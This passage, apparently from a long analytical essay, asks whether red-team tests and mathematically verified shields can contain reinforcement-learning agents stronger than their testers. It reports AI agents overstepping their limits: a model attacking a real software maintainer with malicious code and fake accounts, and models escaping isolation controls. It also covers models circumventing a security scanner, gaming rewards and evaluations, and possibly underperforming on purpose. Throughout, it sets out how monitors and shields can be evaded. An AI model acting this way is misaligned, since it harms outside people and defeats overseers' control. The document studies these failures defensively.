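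The more extreme version, *strong uncontainability*, involves facts that people don't know. Someone from the tenth century might try to cool a house by diverting a stream through it. Even with the exact blueprint of an air conditioner, they would not expect it to cool anything, because it relies on a relation between pressure and temperature that they don't know about. This would be worse for a red team than a lack of imagination, because testers who found such an exploit by chance might discard it as pointless.

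How far this applies depends on the domain. Human psychology is only partly understood, and people have often been surprised by what works on it. Chemistry is understood well enough that we can be confident no agent, however clever, will turn lead into gold with ordinary reagents. A robot's laser scanner is closer to chemistry, since any engineer who saw the tall parcel would understand at once why it worked. The people who walk past the robot all day are harder to predict, and they may get used to stepping aside for it.

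MIRI's *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), a fictional dialogue about computer security, explains why searching for a failure differs so much from hitting one by chance. A program that reads one kilobyte has about 10²⁴⁰⁰ possible inputs. Suppose 10¹⁰⁰ of them make it misbehave. Random testing at a billion inputs per second would not find one before the end of the universe, yet someone who understands the program may be able to construct one. An attacker who sends that input every time has an M of 10²⁴⁰⁰, so passing any feasible number of random tests doesn't limit the attacker's success. The dialogue's security expert says, "What matters isn't so much the 'adversary' part as the optimization part." If that is right, the reasoning applies to a robot that earns reward for deliveries as well as to a burglar.

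### What training has found in practice

The best record of how long such a search can take comes from a game of hide-and-seek. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) trained two teams of agents in a simulated world with walls, movable boxes and two ramps. At each step, the hiders earned a point if no seeker could see any of them and lost a point otherwise, and the seekers earned the reverse. The seekers could not move during the first 40% of each episode, so the hiders had time to prepare. All agents could grab objects and lock them in place, and only the team that had locked an object could unlock it. Neither team earned points directly for using the boxes or ramps.

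| What the agents learned | Total episodes so far (approximate) |
|---|---|
| Hiders build shelters out of boxes | 25 million |
| Seekers use ramps to get into the shelters | 100 million |
| Hiders lock the ramps at the edge of the play area | 110 million |
| Seekers ride on boxes to the shelters | 380 million |
| Hiders lock every box before they build | later still |

Baker and colleagues had expected the locked ramps to be the last development, since the seekers seemed to have lost their only tool. But the seekers learned to bring a box to a locked ramp, climb onto the box and ride it to the shelter. This surprised the designers, even though they had built the simulator so that agents could push themselves along without touching the ground and a box moved with the agent that held it.

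Box riding appeared about 270 million episodes after the ramp defence. A tester who watched the first 100 million of those episodes and saw no box riding could have put its frequency at no more than three in 100 million. That bound would have applied only to the seekers of that period. Training scale also mattered, because runs that used very small batches of experience for each update never converged. A developer who studied only those runs would have missed the later strategies.

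This experiment is also somewhat reassuring. Baker and colleagues think the agents probably won't get beyond these strategies in this world, because its possibilities are limited. When they varied the layouts less, fewer strategies emerged. Nobody had hardened the simulator in advance, and a human tester might have found the trick by pushing boxes around for an afternoon. The result is good evidence that long training can find what designers overlooked, but it doesn't compare an agent with a competent red team.

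OpenAI did enforce limits in 2026 while training GPT-Red to attack other models. In principle, GPT-Red could raise its score by altering parts of the exercise that no real attacker could reach, and Wallace and colleagues describe many ways for an agent to cheat like this. They use ordinary programs and language models to reject invalid attacks, which then earn no reward. They consider these checks highly effective, but they base that on inspection and give no failure rate. If they are right, a safeguard can withstand a very large training run. It probably helps that many of the requirements for a valid attack are narrow enough for a program to check, such as the attack's placement, length and format.

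### Flaws that survived years of testing

Widely used software is better evidence on whether a more capable searcher finds what earlier testers missed, because people and automated tools have been attacking the same programs for decades. In *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security*, Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues (2026) report that Claude Opus 4.6, a model made by their employer, Anthropic, found 22 security flaws in the Firefox browser in two weeks. Mozilla, which develops Firefox, rated 14 of them as high-severity, equal to almost a fifth of the high-severity flaws it fixed in all of 2025.

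The Firefox team then tried an early version of a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview. *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the team's own account that the resulting release fixed 271 flaws. A developer who had assumed that the first 22 were most of the remaining flaws would have been wrong by a factor of more than ten. The two searches may have differed in effort as well as in the model, so the increase can't be attributed to capability alone.

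Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and a 16-year-old one in FFmpeg, which many programs use to handle video. Automated testing tools had run the faulty line of FFmpeg code five million times without catching the problem. If those runs had been independent trials, the rule of three would have put the chance of a failure below one in a million per run. That bound may be correct, but only for the inputs those tools generate.

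These accounts come from a company with a product to sell, though Mozilla's fixes independently support the Firefox figures. SecurityWeek notes that totals like the 271 can include extra hardening and bugs in code that nobody could exploit, and that Mozilla had not described the types of flaw.

Bobby Holley, Firefox's chief technology officer, doubts that future models will discover forms of vulnerability beyond human understanding. Mozilla saw no bug among the 271 that an elite human researcher couldn't have found. But elite researchers had not found these flaws, and it makes little difference to the operator of a safeguard whether testers couldn't understand a gap or only lacked the resources to find it. The evidence supports the premise that a stronger searcher considers options its testers did not, but not the idea that it would find exploits people couldn't recognize.

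The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic's Mythos* also reports Holley's conclusion that defects are finite in number and defenders can at last find them all. If so, a strong searcher helps the defender most, because each flaw needs fixing only once. This is plausible for code that stays the same, but less so for a learned agent, because every further round of training changes the policy and may open new gaps. Defenders would also need a way to know when they had found the last defect.

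### How many attempts does the agent really get?

The agent can make more attempts than the testers only if the safeguard is there during training. If engineers add the monitor after training, the agent has had no practice against it and starts 3,000 attempts behind the red team.

Even with the monitor in place, most episodes don't test it. If only one in 10,000 of the robot's ten million deliveries seriously tests the monitor, the robot makes 1,000 serious attempts, a third as many as the red team. The true share depends on how often the safeguard gets in the robot's way. A speed limit near people slows the robot many times a day, so training would test that limit constantly. An emergency stop that almost never triggers would be tested much less often.

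A rare success may also fail to catch on. In the simplest form of policy-gradient training, which adjusts the policy in the direction that raises expected reward, suppose the robot chooses a manoeuvre with probability x and gains an extra reward Δ from it. The average push on its preference for the manoeuvre is then

Δ × x(1 − x).

At x = 1/100,000, this push is about 25,000 times weaker than at x = 1/2. The robot could use the exploit a hundred times and still lose it as training reinforced a more common behavior. The steady doubling in the earlier example was therefore too fast, at least for the early rounds. Slow starts like this may partly explain why the hide-and-seek agents needed so many episodes. But they offer little safety if developers keep training for longer.

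Developers can also watch the agent's search while it happens. If cameras that don't depend on the scanner record the training runs, 100 violations in ten million deliveries will leave 100 recordings, so developers can see flaws that a red team would otherwise have to find. This helps only if the cameras capture what the reward and the monitor both miss. The robot hand that learned to look as though it was grasping an object fooled the people who watched it on video.

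Red teams have other advantages that counts of attempts leave out and that a deployed agent can't count on. Besides reading the monitor's code, the warehouse testers can place the robot in the most awkward position and repeat the scene. Similarly, when GPT-Red tried out a draft, it sometimes saw everything the defending model did in response, according to Wallace and colleagues. Often it also received the probabilities of the words the model produced, and other models judged its drafts. The training discarded these practice runs, so the defender never built up a record of the attacker's failures.

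Such help can make up for having far fewer attempts. Uesato and colleagues' guided search found failures of the simulated humanoid 3,100 times faster than random testing. If the warehouse team could match that speedup, its 3,000 attempts would be equivalent to about 9.3 million random ones, nearly as many as the robot's ten million deliveries. The agent won't necessarily have more computing power than the red team either, since GPT-Red's training was on the scale of OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning runs.

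These are strong objections to the claim that no red team could keep up, but they give less reason to trust any particular test that found no problems. Inside knowledge speeds up the search where testers already suspect a problem, and the people who ran automated tools on FFmpeg had the source code. GPT-Red's budget went into finding prompt injections, which is a different problem from finding ways for an agent to get round its own monitor. A developer would have to pay separately to search for those, and pay again for each new agent.

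After deployment, the agent's position is usually worse. It gets fewer attempts, and the operator may notice a failed one and switch it off. Let s be the chance that an attempt succeeds and d the chance that the operator notices a failed attempt and stops the agent. If the agent keeps trying until one or the other happens, the probability that it ever succeeds is

s / [s + (1 − s)d].

With s at one in 1,000 and d at 10%, the agent's chance of success is only about 1%, however many attempts it would otherwise have made. If the operator notices just one failure in 1,000, that chance rises to 50%. But an agent that learned a working exploit in training might have an s of one half, and it would then succeed 91% of the time even if the operator noticed a tenth of its failures. Noticing failures therefore protects well against an agent that still has to search, but poorly against one that finished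 its search earlier. An agent can also search where the operator can't see it, as GPT-Red did before it approached the vending machine.

One gap can be enough even when there are several safeguards, because they may share it. If a monitor and a shield each have a 1% chance of missing a dangerous manoeuvre, both will miss it only once in 10,000 times, provided they fail independently. MIRI's dialogue gives a reason to doubt that independence. Hiding a password behind seven keys in seven places doesn't make it seven times safer, because an attacker who can get two of the keys has probably found a way to get the rest. Similarly, if the warehouse monitor and shield both use the laser scanner, the tall parcel blinds them together, so the second safeguard adds almost nothing when the first fails.

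### Does the agent have to be looking for a gap?

According to Anthropic, Mythos Preview found flaws in browsers and operating systems when a user directed it to look. An agent that could find a gap in its safeguard may still have no tendency to search for one. This is perhaps the most natural objection to the argument, and until recently there was little evidence about it outside games and simulators.

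In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran a cybersecurity exercise in which models had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI deliberately left internet access on, and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the cyber safeguards on its general-release models were off. Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances* includes AISI's statement that an agent took unsanctioned action against real people and organizations in ten of 122 runs. Nine of those ten were among the 43 runs of Claude Mythos 5. In the worst case, it tried to get malicious code into a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer. The maintainer refused the code, and UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports no real-world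 harm.

Nobody had asked the model to attack outsiders. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) think the most likely explanation is a drive to complete the assigned task, although they call this hard to analyse. They replayed the incident in a simulation and added information to the model's notes indicating that the maintainer was a real person who was not part of the exercise. With 16 such additions, Mythos 5 continued the attack in every replay, even though it usually recognized that this would harm a real person when asked separately. When the notes also contained an explicit instruction not to attack, it still continued in 3 of 25 replays.

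The model often justified itself by concluding that the maintainer was simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 types of clearly invalid reasoning in the tested models' answers, and every instance they found supported that conclusion. An agent can evidently treat a limit as an obstacle to its task without separately aiming to escape.

The team also built 100 simulated exercises to see how common this behaviour was. The table shows the share of runs in which each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and the main explanation in its written reasoning when it did not.

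| Model | Attempted delivery | Main reason for not proceeding |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
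| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical barriers |

Neither GPT-5.5 nor Opus 5.5 attempted a delivery, but their reasons differed. GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because it saw practical obstacles, so a more skilled model might not stop. OpenAI's two more capable models attempted deliveries in 7% and 32% of runs. Opus 5.5 stopped mainly because an attack would be out of scope or harmful, which is more reassuring. However, Anthropic's newer models were also much more likely to suspect that their alignment was being tested, so Järviniemi and colleagues can't tell how much of the improvement is real. GPT-6 Astra's figure is also uncertain, because it described the results of its actions as fabricated in 89% of its runs.

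The later Anthropic models attempted far fewer attacks than Mythos 5 did, so the tendency to break limits doesn't simply rise with capability. The incident also doesn't show an agent searching its way past a strong safeguard, because the exercise relied mainly on an instruction to limit its scope, and no technical barrier kept the agent off the internet.

The incident gives some support to the idea that people notice failed attempts, because the maintainer spotted the malicious code without AISI's help. But according to AISI's technical report, which Willison quotes, the activity ran from 25 to 28 July, and AISI detected it only on the last day. Anthropic had four similar incidents after a misconfiguration connected its models to the internet during tests meant to be offline. To check for others, Anthropic had Claude review 9.2 million transcripts. Claude found no more of similar severity,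 but a search of that size after the event is very different from an operator seeing a failed attempt and shutting the agent down.

Some people who work with unreleased models think the problem is already worse than these tests suggest. For *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen sources familiar with the companies' internal debates, who described the newest models as difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. The article attributes part of the difficulty to reinforcement learning, because more capable systems get better at gaming their rewards, including by bypassing guardrails when that raises their score.

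That is very close to the argument's second premise, and it comes from people with access to the strongest models. But the sources are unnamed, and the article doesn't describe the safeguards, the number of tests or the failure rates, so readers can't tell whether the models defeated well-built safeguards or poor ones. The sources also disagree about whether the problem can be fixed. OpenAI responded that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic responded that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back.

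MIRI's dialogue recommends that an AI system never run a search that would do harm if it succeeded, because developers would then depend on their defences being cleverer than the search. Preventing such searches is hard in a robot that is rewarded more for arriving sooner. The dialogue allows one alternative, which is to give the system no way to misbehave, so that a more intelligent attacker gains nothing.

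## Does a mathematically verified shield hold whatever the agent's strength?

With a good model of the environment, engineers can build a shield that leaves an agent almost no way to misbehave. The shield blocks any action that, according to the model, would leave the agent unable to stay safe. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) introduced this idea to reinforcement learning. Its proof covers every agent that acts through the shield, so engineers don't have to extrapolate from weaker agents to stronger ones.

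### Building a shield for the warehouse robot

Engineers start with a model of the environment that must include everything that could happen, though it need not predict what will. Suppose the warehouse robot has three speeds: 0.4, 1.0 and 1.5 metres per second. At the start of each second, it can speed up or slow down by one setting. People walk at up to 1.5 metres per second in any direction. The model tracks only the robot's speed and its distance from the nearest person.

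The engineers then write down the safety property, a precise statement of what must never happen. Here, the robot must never drive at half a metre per second or more while a person is within three metres.

Next, a program computes the situations from which the robot can keep to this rule indefinitely. It treats the problem as a game against an environment that always makes the worst move the model allows. It starts with a list of the situations that break the rule, adds any from which the robot can't be sure of avoiding those on the list, and repeats this until there is nothing left to add. For example, a robot driving at 1.5 metres per second can only slow to 1.0 for the next second. In that second, the robot and a person walking towards it can close a gap of 2.5 metres. If the person is within 5.5 metres, the robot can no longer be sure of keeping to the rule, even though it has not yet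 broken it.

The situations that remain form the winning region. The shield permits an action only if every outcome in the model leaves the robot inside that region:

| Speed for the next second | Most the gap can shrink | Gap needed afterwards | Distance at which the shield permits it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 m/s | 1.9 m | none | any |
| 1.0 m/s | 2.5 m | over 3 m | over 5.5 m |
| 1.5 m/s | 3.0 m | over 5.5 m | over 8.5 m |

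A monitor that let the robot drive at full speed until someone was three metres away would act too late. Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a 100-litre water tank whose valve must stay open for at least three seconds once it opens. The valve can let in two litres a second, so the shield prevents it from opening when the tank holds more than 93 litres.

The filter that runs alongside the agent can be very short. Shi, He and colleagues (2024) show one for a small drone in *Synthesizing Efficient and Permissive Programmatic Runtime Shields for Neural Policies*. It computes a command from a simple controller that they verified, −0.48η − 1.29ω, where η is the drone's tilt and ω is its angular velocity. If the neural network's command differs from this by more than 0.59, the filter uses the simple controller's command instead.

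### A guarantee for every policy

The robot starts in the winning region, where the shield always has at least one action to permit. Every permitted action keeps the robot in the region, so it never breaks the rule. This holds however the policy chooses among the permitted actions, whether it drives at random, has trained for a very long time or is trying to run people over.

No amount of testing provides this. Within the model, the shielded robot's failure rate is zero, however well an attacker chooses its attempts.

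*Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Corsi, Amir and colleagues, 2024) shows that tests can miss failures that a formal check finds. Corsi and colleagues trained more than 250 agents to steer around obstacles and selected the five best. None of the five had a collision in 100 random trials, but a formal check of their neural networks found inputs that would make each of them crash. With a shield, none of them crashed. The shield overrode only 5% to 11% of their actions, but checking every action took 31 to 40 times as much computation as running the agent alone. To reduce this computation, Corsi and colleagues run the shield only in regions where they haven't proved that the agent is safe without it.

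Testing can also fail to reveal a faulty shield. In *Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Kim, Corsi and colleagues (2024) added a rule that stops a robot from repeating an action in the same place, so that it wouldn't go round in circles. If this rule is too strict, the robot can end up with no permitted action. One version of the shield never left the robot in that position in 500 test episodes, but a formal check proved that it could.

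The guarantee can also cover uncertainty about the environment. In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) replace the single model with a set of possible environments. They prove that every policy that complies with their shield keeps the probability of ever breaking the rule at or below a chosen limit p in every environment in the set, even if an adversary picks the worst one for that policy.

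### How a stronger agent could still cause harm

These proofs apply to the real warehouse only if the model fits it. Suppose someone runs towards the robot at 3 metres per second, twice the maximum in the model. The shield lets the robot drive at 1.0 metre per second when the runner is 5.6 metres away, and a second later the runner is 1.6 metres away. In the construction by Alshiekh and colleagues, an observation that the model rules out counts as a win for the shield, because the shield only has to work in environments that fit the model. From then on, the shield permits every action. Engineers can add a rule that stops the robot instead, but the theorem doesn't require one.

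The model might also leave out something the robot can change. A robot takes longer to brake when it carries more parcels, but the warehouse model ignores its load. Or the model might not distinguish safe situations from dangerous ones. In Pranger and Könighofer's software, the user writes a function that translates the agent's observations into states of the model. If that function ignores whether the floor is wet, the shield is reliable only if the engineers assumed that the robot always takes as long to brake as it would on a wet floor.

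Even with a perfect model, a shield can approve an unsafe action if the robot's readings are wrong, because it checks the action against the wrong state. This can happen when an attacker tampers with the scanner or a tall parcel blocks it. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields* (2023) includes sensor noise in the shield's calculations. This should help when engineers know how often the sensors fail, but a robot that learns to block its own scanner changes how often they fail.

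The agent may also be able to take actions that the shield doesn't filter. A shield that checks only speed commands would not stop the robot from tipping a parcel onto someone's foot. The safety property may also not cover every harm. At 0.4 metres per second, the robot could crush a person against a rack without breaking the speed limit.

The theorem remains true for a stronger agent, but such an agent may bring about these situations more often. For example, if heavy loads earn more reward, the robot could carry one on every trip, even if the red team rarely or never tested them.

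Two features of shields make such a gap more serious. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that their shield interferes as little as possible, so its only margin for errors in the model is what the engineers built in. They also point out that an agent trained behind a shield that corrects its actions may never learn to avoid unsafe ones, so the shield must stay on after training. If the shield then fails, the agent may not avoid unsafe actions on its own.

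Kim and colleagues tested a shield with an incomplete view of its surroundings on a robot with a bad policy. They cut off the scanner data from a trained policy, so that the robot drove blind, but the shield still received the data. Without the shield, the robot collided in 78% of runs. With a shield that only prevented collisions, it had none in 500 runs but reached its target in just 40% of them, mostly because it made too little progress before time ran out. Two improvements that kept the robot moving raised its success rate to 69%, but it then collided in about 1% of runs. Kim and colleagues attribute these collisions to obstacles that the scanner missed because it had a limited number of beams. This is still a large drop from 78%, but the blind policy was not exploiting the scanner's blind spots. A policy that earned more reward by driving through them might collide much more often.

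### What a risk threshold limits

A shield that allows only actions certain to be safe is useless where every action carries some risk, such as on a slippery floor, because it would block them all. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2018) therefore proposed shields that keep the agent within the safety rule with high probability. But the same threshold for acceptable risk can mean very different things in different shields.

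Pranger and Könighofer apply it to each action separately. The risk of taking action a in state s is

risk(s, a) = Σ P(s, a, s′) × r(s′),

where P(s, a, s′) is the probability of moving to state s′, and r(s′) is the lowest probability of harm that any policy could achieve from there. The shield permits the action if its risk is no higher than the threshold. If no action qualifies, it permits the least risky ones, however risky they are.

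This calculation assumes that the agent will behave as safely as possible from the next step on. Suppose that driving past a person at full speed has a 0.1% chance of causing harm and that the robot could then avoid all further risk. A shield with a threshold of 0.1% permits this. At the next step, it permits the same thing again, because the risk already taken no longer counts. If the robot uses the full allowance at each of 1,000 steps, the probability of harm is

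1 − (1 − 0.001)^1,000 ≈ 63%.

A less capable policy might find only ten opportunities to gain by taking the risk, for a total risk of 1%. Tests of that policy would badly underestimate the risk from one that had learned to use every opportunity. With this type of threshold, the agent's strength matters even if the model is perfect.

Pranger and Könighofer ran their own experiments with agents that were far from the worst case. They trained the agents to cross slippery ground beside lava, with shields set to thresholds of 1% and 0.1%, and few accidents occurred with either shield. But the agents lost a point whenever they slid into the lava, so the penalty trained them to avoid it even without a shield.

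*Towards Responsible AI* (2025) describes a version of the shield by Jansen and colleagues with a relative threshold, which permits an action if its chance of avoiding harm is at least λ times that of the safest available action. If the safest action avoids harm 90% of the time and λ is one half, the shield also permits an action that avoids it only 45% of the time.

Hamel-De le Court and two other colleagues bound the risk of the whole run instead. In *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025), they object that the earlier probabilistic shields come with no formal guarantee for the policy and may violate safety in practice. Their own shield gives the agent a risk budget q, which starts at p. Before each action, the agent assigns a budget α(s′) to every state that might follow. The shield requires that

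Σ P(s, a, s′) × α(s′) ≤ q,

and that no state receives less than the lowest probability of harm achievable from it. An unsafe state therefore always needs a budget of 1. If the robot starts with a budget of 0.1% and takes the fast pass, the 0.1% chance of harm uses up everything, and the robot must avoid all risk from then on. It could instead take several smaller risks, but the total can't exceed p under any policy the shield permits.

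Such a shield has to keep track of how much risk the agent has already taken. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) omits this record to keep the computation manageable, and acknowledges that the agent may then reach states where the guarantee no longer holds. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* shows that a probabilistic shield can't combine the strongest guarantee of safety with the strongest guarantee of freedom for the agent. Its "optimistic" shield doesn't intervene until the extra risk the policy has taken passes the threshold.

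Operators also have to decide what counts as a run. If each delivery gets a fresh budget, the risks add up. To keep the total at 0.1% over 10,000 deliveries, each could have a budget of only one in ten million.

### Learning the model from data

Probabilistic shields need transition probabilities, which engineers rarely know exactly. In their work on robust shielding, Hamel-De le Court and colleagues estimate them by trying each action in each state many times. They compute an interval around each estimate and build one shield to work in every environment that fits the intervals. The safety guarantee holds in the real environment if the intervals contain the true probabilities, which they do with a chosen confidence, such as 95%.

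They compared this robust method with a shield that treats the estimates as exact. They tested both in variants of three simulated tasks, including the arcade game Pac-Man, using between 10 and 20,000 samples for each action in each state. With small and moderate samples, the non-robust shield often fell short of the required safety level, though its agents earned high rewards. The robust shields met the requirement wherever the team could build them, but their agents earned less until the samples were large. In one version of Pac-Man, the smallest samples left so much uncertainty that no robust shield could meet the requirement.

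The proof is the main evidence for the robust shields' safety, because the team measured safety in only 15 episodes for each of three training runs. Even if none of the 45 episodes had a safety failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate would be about 7%, by the rule of three.

The statistical limits of clean test results also apply to the model itself. If the engineers never see the robot skid in 3,000 samples, a 95% interval for the probability of a skid still extends to 0.12%. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues note that sampling alone can't prove that an event is impossible. They therefore assume either that engineers already know which events are possible or that every possible event has at least some minimum probability. An event as rare as someone running through the warehouse once a year could easily fall below that minimum.

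Still, it is better to have this uncertainty in the model than in the agent. The floor is just as slippery under a more capable robot, so the operator can reuse the measurements for the next robot policy. The operator can't reuse them if the new policy can change what the engineers measured, for example by carrying heavier loads.

Some methods avoid an explicit model. *ProSh* (2025), for example, uses a learned estimate of future risk, so its guarantee depends on the estimate's accuracy. A stronger agent might seek out states where the estimate is too low. *ProSh*'s theoretical results also cover only deterministic environments.

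### Shields that adapt as they run

If engineers allow for every possible environment, the shield may be so cautious that the agent can hardly do its job. Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, start with cautious limits and relax them as measurements come in. Their main example is a train that must stop before a point e. The basic version of the shield permits the train to accelerate only if

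x + vT + AT²/2 + (v + AT)²/(2B) ≤ e,

where x is its position, v its speed, A its acceleration, B its braking rate and T the longest time until the next decision. The first three terms give the train's position if it accelerates for the whole of that time, and the last is the distance it then needs to stop.

On a track of unknown slope, the effective braking rate is uncertain. The shield starts from the steepest slope the engineers consider possible, then uses noisy measurements to find a less pessimistic limit. Each new limit might be wrong, so its probability of error counts towards a fixed allowed total. By the theorem, any agent stays safe with a probability of at least one minus that total.

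The agent can choose which measurements to combine and how much of the budget to spend on them. Letting it see the measurements first would be dangerous, because it could keep only those that happened to suggest a gentle slope, so Feng and colleagues hide the values from it. They also forbid it to reuse a measurement at a later step, since the train's new position might reveal something about the earlier values. These precautions work however good the agent is at manipulating statistics.

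The table gives their results, averaged over repeated training runs. The shielded agents never crashed, with or without adaptation.

| Task | Crashes in training without a shield | Reward without a shield | Reward with a fixed shield | Reward with an adaptive shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train on one hilly track | 111 | 8.3 | 5.5 | 7.0 |
| Train on varied, uneven tracks | 103 | 10.0 | 5.8 | 9.1 |
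| Train on varied, smoother tracks with noisier sensors | 94 | 9.5 | 5.8 | 9.1 |
| Robot finding a bridge at night | 326 | 3.9 | −5.0 | 4.2 |
| Aircraft avoiding another aircraft | 987 | 6.7 | 4.5 | 6.6 |

The adaptive shields recovered much or all of the reward lost under the fixed shields. In the aircraft task, the shield at first treats the other pilot as an adversary. It permits gentler manoeuvres only once there is evidence that the other aircraft is following the collision-avoidance rules.

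The tracks varied, but only within limits the engineers had set in advance. The theorem requires this, so the absence of crashes shows that the shields work as intended in environments that fit their assumptions. Feng and colleagues did not test them on a slope steeper than the assumed maximum. On such a slope, the train might need more distance to stop than the shield allows for, and the shield could let it accelerate when it was already too late to brake.

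## How can testers allow for an agent stronger than they are?

A shield's proof covers every agent, but only in environments that fit the model. Most safeguards have no such proof, so their testers have to allow for a stronger agent in other ways. They can help the red team or have the agent attack its own safeguard. They can also measure how much their search misses and leave a margin for that.

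### Giving the red team a head start

To have a 95% chance of finding the 50,000-hour exploit described earlier within 1,000 hours, a red team would need enough help to search 150 times faster.

Testers can gain some of that speed from access the agent lacks. The warehouse testers can read the monitor's code, repeat scenes, and get a hint whenever the monitor only just reacted in time. Outside testers sometimes get similar help. OpenAI reports that it tested its safeguards against biological misuse jointly with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK's AISI. According to brainai-pro.pages.dev's *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI to strengthen AI safety* (2025), a summary of OpenAI's account, the testers had non-public tools and design details, and AISI reported more than a dozen vulnerabilities. We can't tell how much the access helped without comparing that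 result with one from a team that had only public material.

Testers can also weaken the safeguard. Suppose the robot has a monitor and a shield, and the red team attacks it with the shield switched off. A manoeuvre that defeats both should also defeat the monitor alone, so finding no successful attacks against the weakened system is stronger evidence than finding none against the full system. After 3,000 failed attempts against the monitor alone, the upper bound on the success rate is 0.1% per attempt. If the shield independently stops nine in ten of the manoeuvres that get past the monitor, the bound for the full system is 0.01%.

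This reasoning fails when the safeguard itself causes the accident. Some of the near-collisions in the ACAS X tests happened because the system issued a climb instruction at the wrong moment, and they would not have occurred in a test with the system switched off.

Weakening the safeguards also makes the test more dangerous. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes cybersecurity tests in which the company reduced its models' safeguards to measure the full risk. The models got around the controls meant to isolate them. They compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, although nobody had told them to target that company. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) concludes from later tests that the company's normal safeguards would have prevented the incident.

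### Using the agent as the attacker

Testers can use a copy of the agent, which is as capable as the agent was when they copied it. The warehouse operator could copy the robot's policy and keep training the copy in a simulator, rewarding it for speeding near people. OpenAI did something similar when it trained GPT-Red from a copy of GPT-5.5.

There is some evidence that agents can find weaknesses in their own safeguards. OpenAI describes a long-running model that worked around a security scanner through a series of steps, each of which could look acceptable on its own. The model told the user, and wrote in its reasoning, that it was doing this to circumvent the scanner. OpenAI paused internal use of the model, redesigned its monitoring to follow whole sequences of actions and built new tests from such incidents. If testers had let a copy of the model attack the scanner in a simulation, they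 might have found the same blind spot earlier.

The copy may not try its hardest, though. AISI's December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that models could sometimes underperform on purpose when told to, but no evidence that they did so spontaneously. The report covers models released up to October 2025, so it is weak evidence about current ones.

A copy can also score well by breaking the test instead of the safeguard. In July 2026, AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Testers need to check that each success really defeated the safeguard, as they would with any automated attacker. A copy also soon falls behind if the deployed agent keeps learning, so testers have to make a new one after each substantial round of training.

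### Planting known flaws

A red team that finds nothing may have faced a good safeguard or searched badly. To tell these apart, the operator can plant flaws and count how many the team finds. This is Kaur's positive control, applied to individual flaws.

Suppose engineers secretly plant 20 flaws in the warehouse robot's safeguards, such as a blind spot in the scanner. The red team finds 15 of them, along with six flaws that nobody planted. If real flaws are as easy to find as planted ones, the team has found about 75% of the real flaws, so there are about 6 ÷ 0.75 = 8 in total, two of them undiscovered. Even if the team had found all 20 planted flaws, it could still be missing up to 14% of similar flaws, at 95% confidence.

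The estimate will be too optimistic if real flaws are harder to find than planted ones. This is likely, because engineers can only plant flaws they have thought of. They can reduce the problem by planting flaws of varying difficulty. If they planted ten that each took an average of 50,000 hours to find, a team with 1,000 hours would miss all ten 82% of the time. The operator would then know from the missed flaws that a clean result from this team doesn't rule out flaws that hard to find. Measuring such difficulty directly would take a very long search, but engineers can rank planted flaws by how many teams find them.

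Published test results are rarely this informative. Kaur reviewed nine public disclosures from developers and found only one measurement that gave the exact numbers of both harmful results and trials. None of the disclosures reported how much the trials depended on one another.

Planted flaws can also show whether the contained agent exploits a weakness when it finds one. OpenAI built such traps, called honeypots, from the hardest tasks in the tests that led to the Hugging Face incident. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, tried to get into the surrounding security infrastructure in 56% of runs, while GPT-6 Astra never tried. Astra's result is less reassuring if there were few runs or if it recognised the traps. The result also provides little evidence about weaknesses that are hard to find, because the testers chose these targets in advance.

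### How long does a margin last?

Testers can keep attacking a safeguard until it fails and report how much effort that took. The safety margin is this effort divided by the effort they expect from the strongest real attacker. If the safeguard never fails, the testers' total effort is only a lower limit on the effort needed to break it.

For certain kinds of malicious request, AISI found that experts needed 40 times as much effort to jailbreak one model as another released six months earlier. It also found vulnerabilities in every system it tested. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, AISI researcher Davies similarly reports that the time needed rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours over six months. Davies credits developers' engineering work for the increase, since a model's general capability explained only about 10% of the variation in its resistance to jailbreaks.

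The time to the first exploit depends heavily on luck. Suppose a team has the same chance of success in every hour and succeeds after seven. The 90% confidence interval for the average time would run from 2.3 to 137 hours. If ten separate teams took seven hours on average, the interval would narrow to between 4.5 and 13 hours. A 40-fold difference is unlikely to be luck alone, but one campaign is a poor basis for a precise margin.

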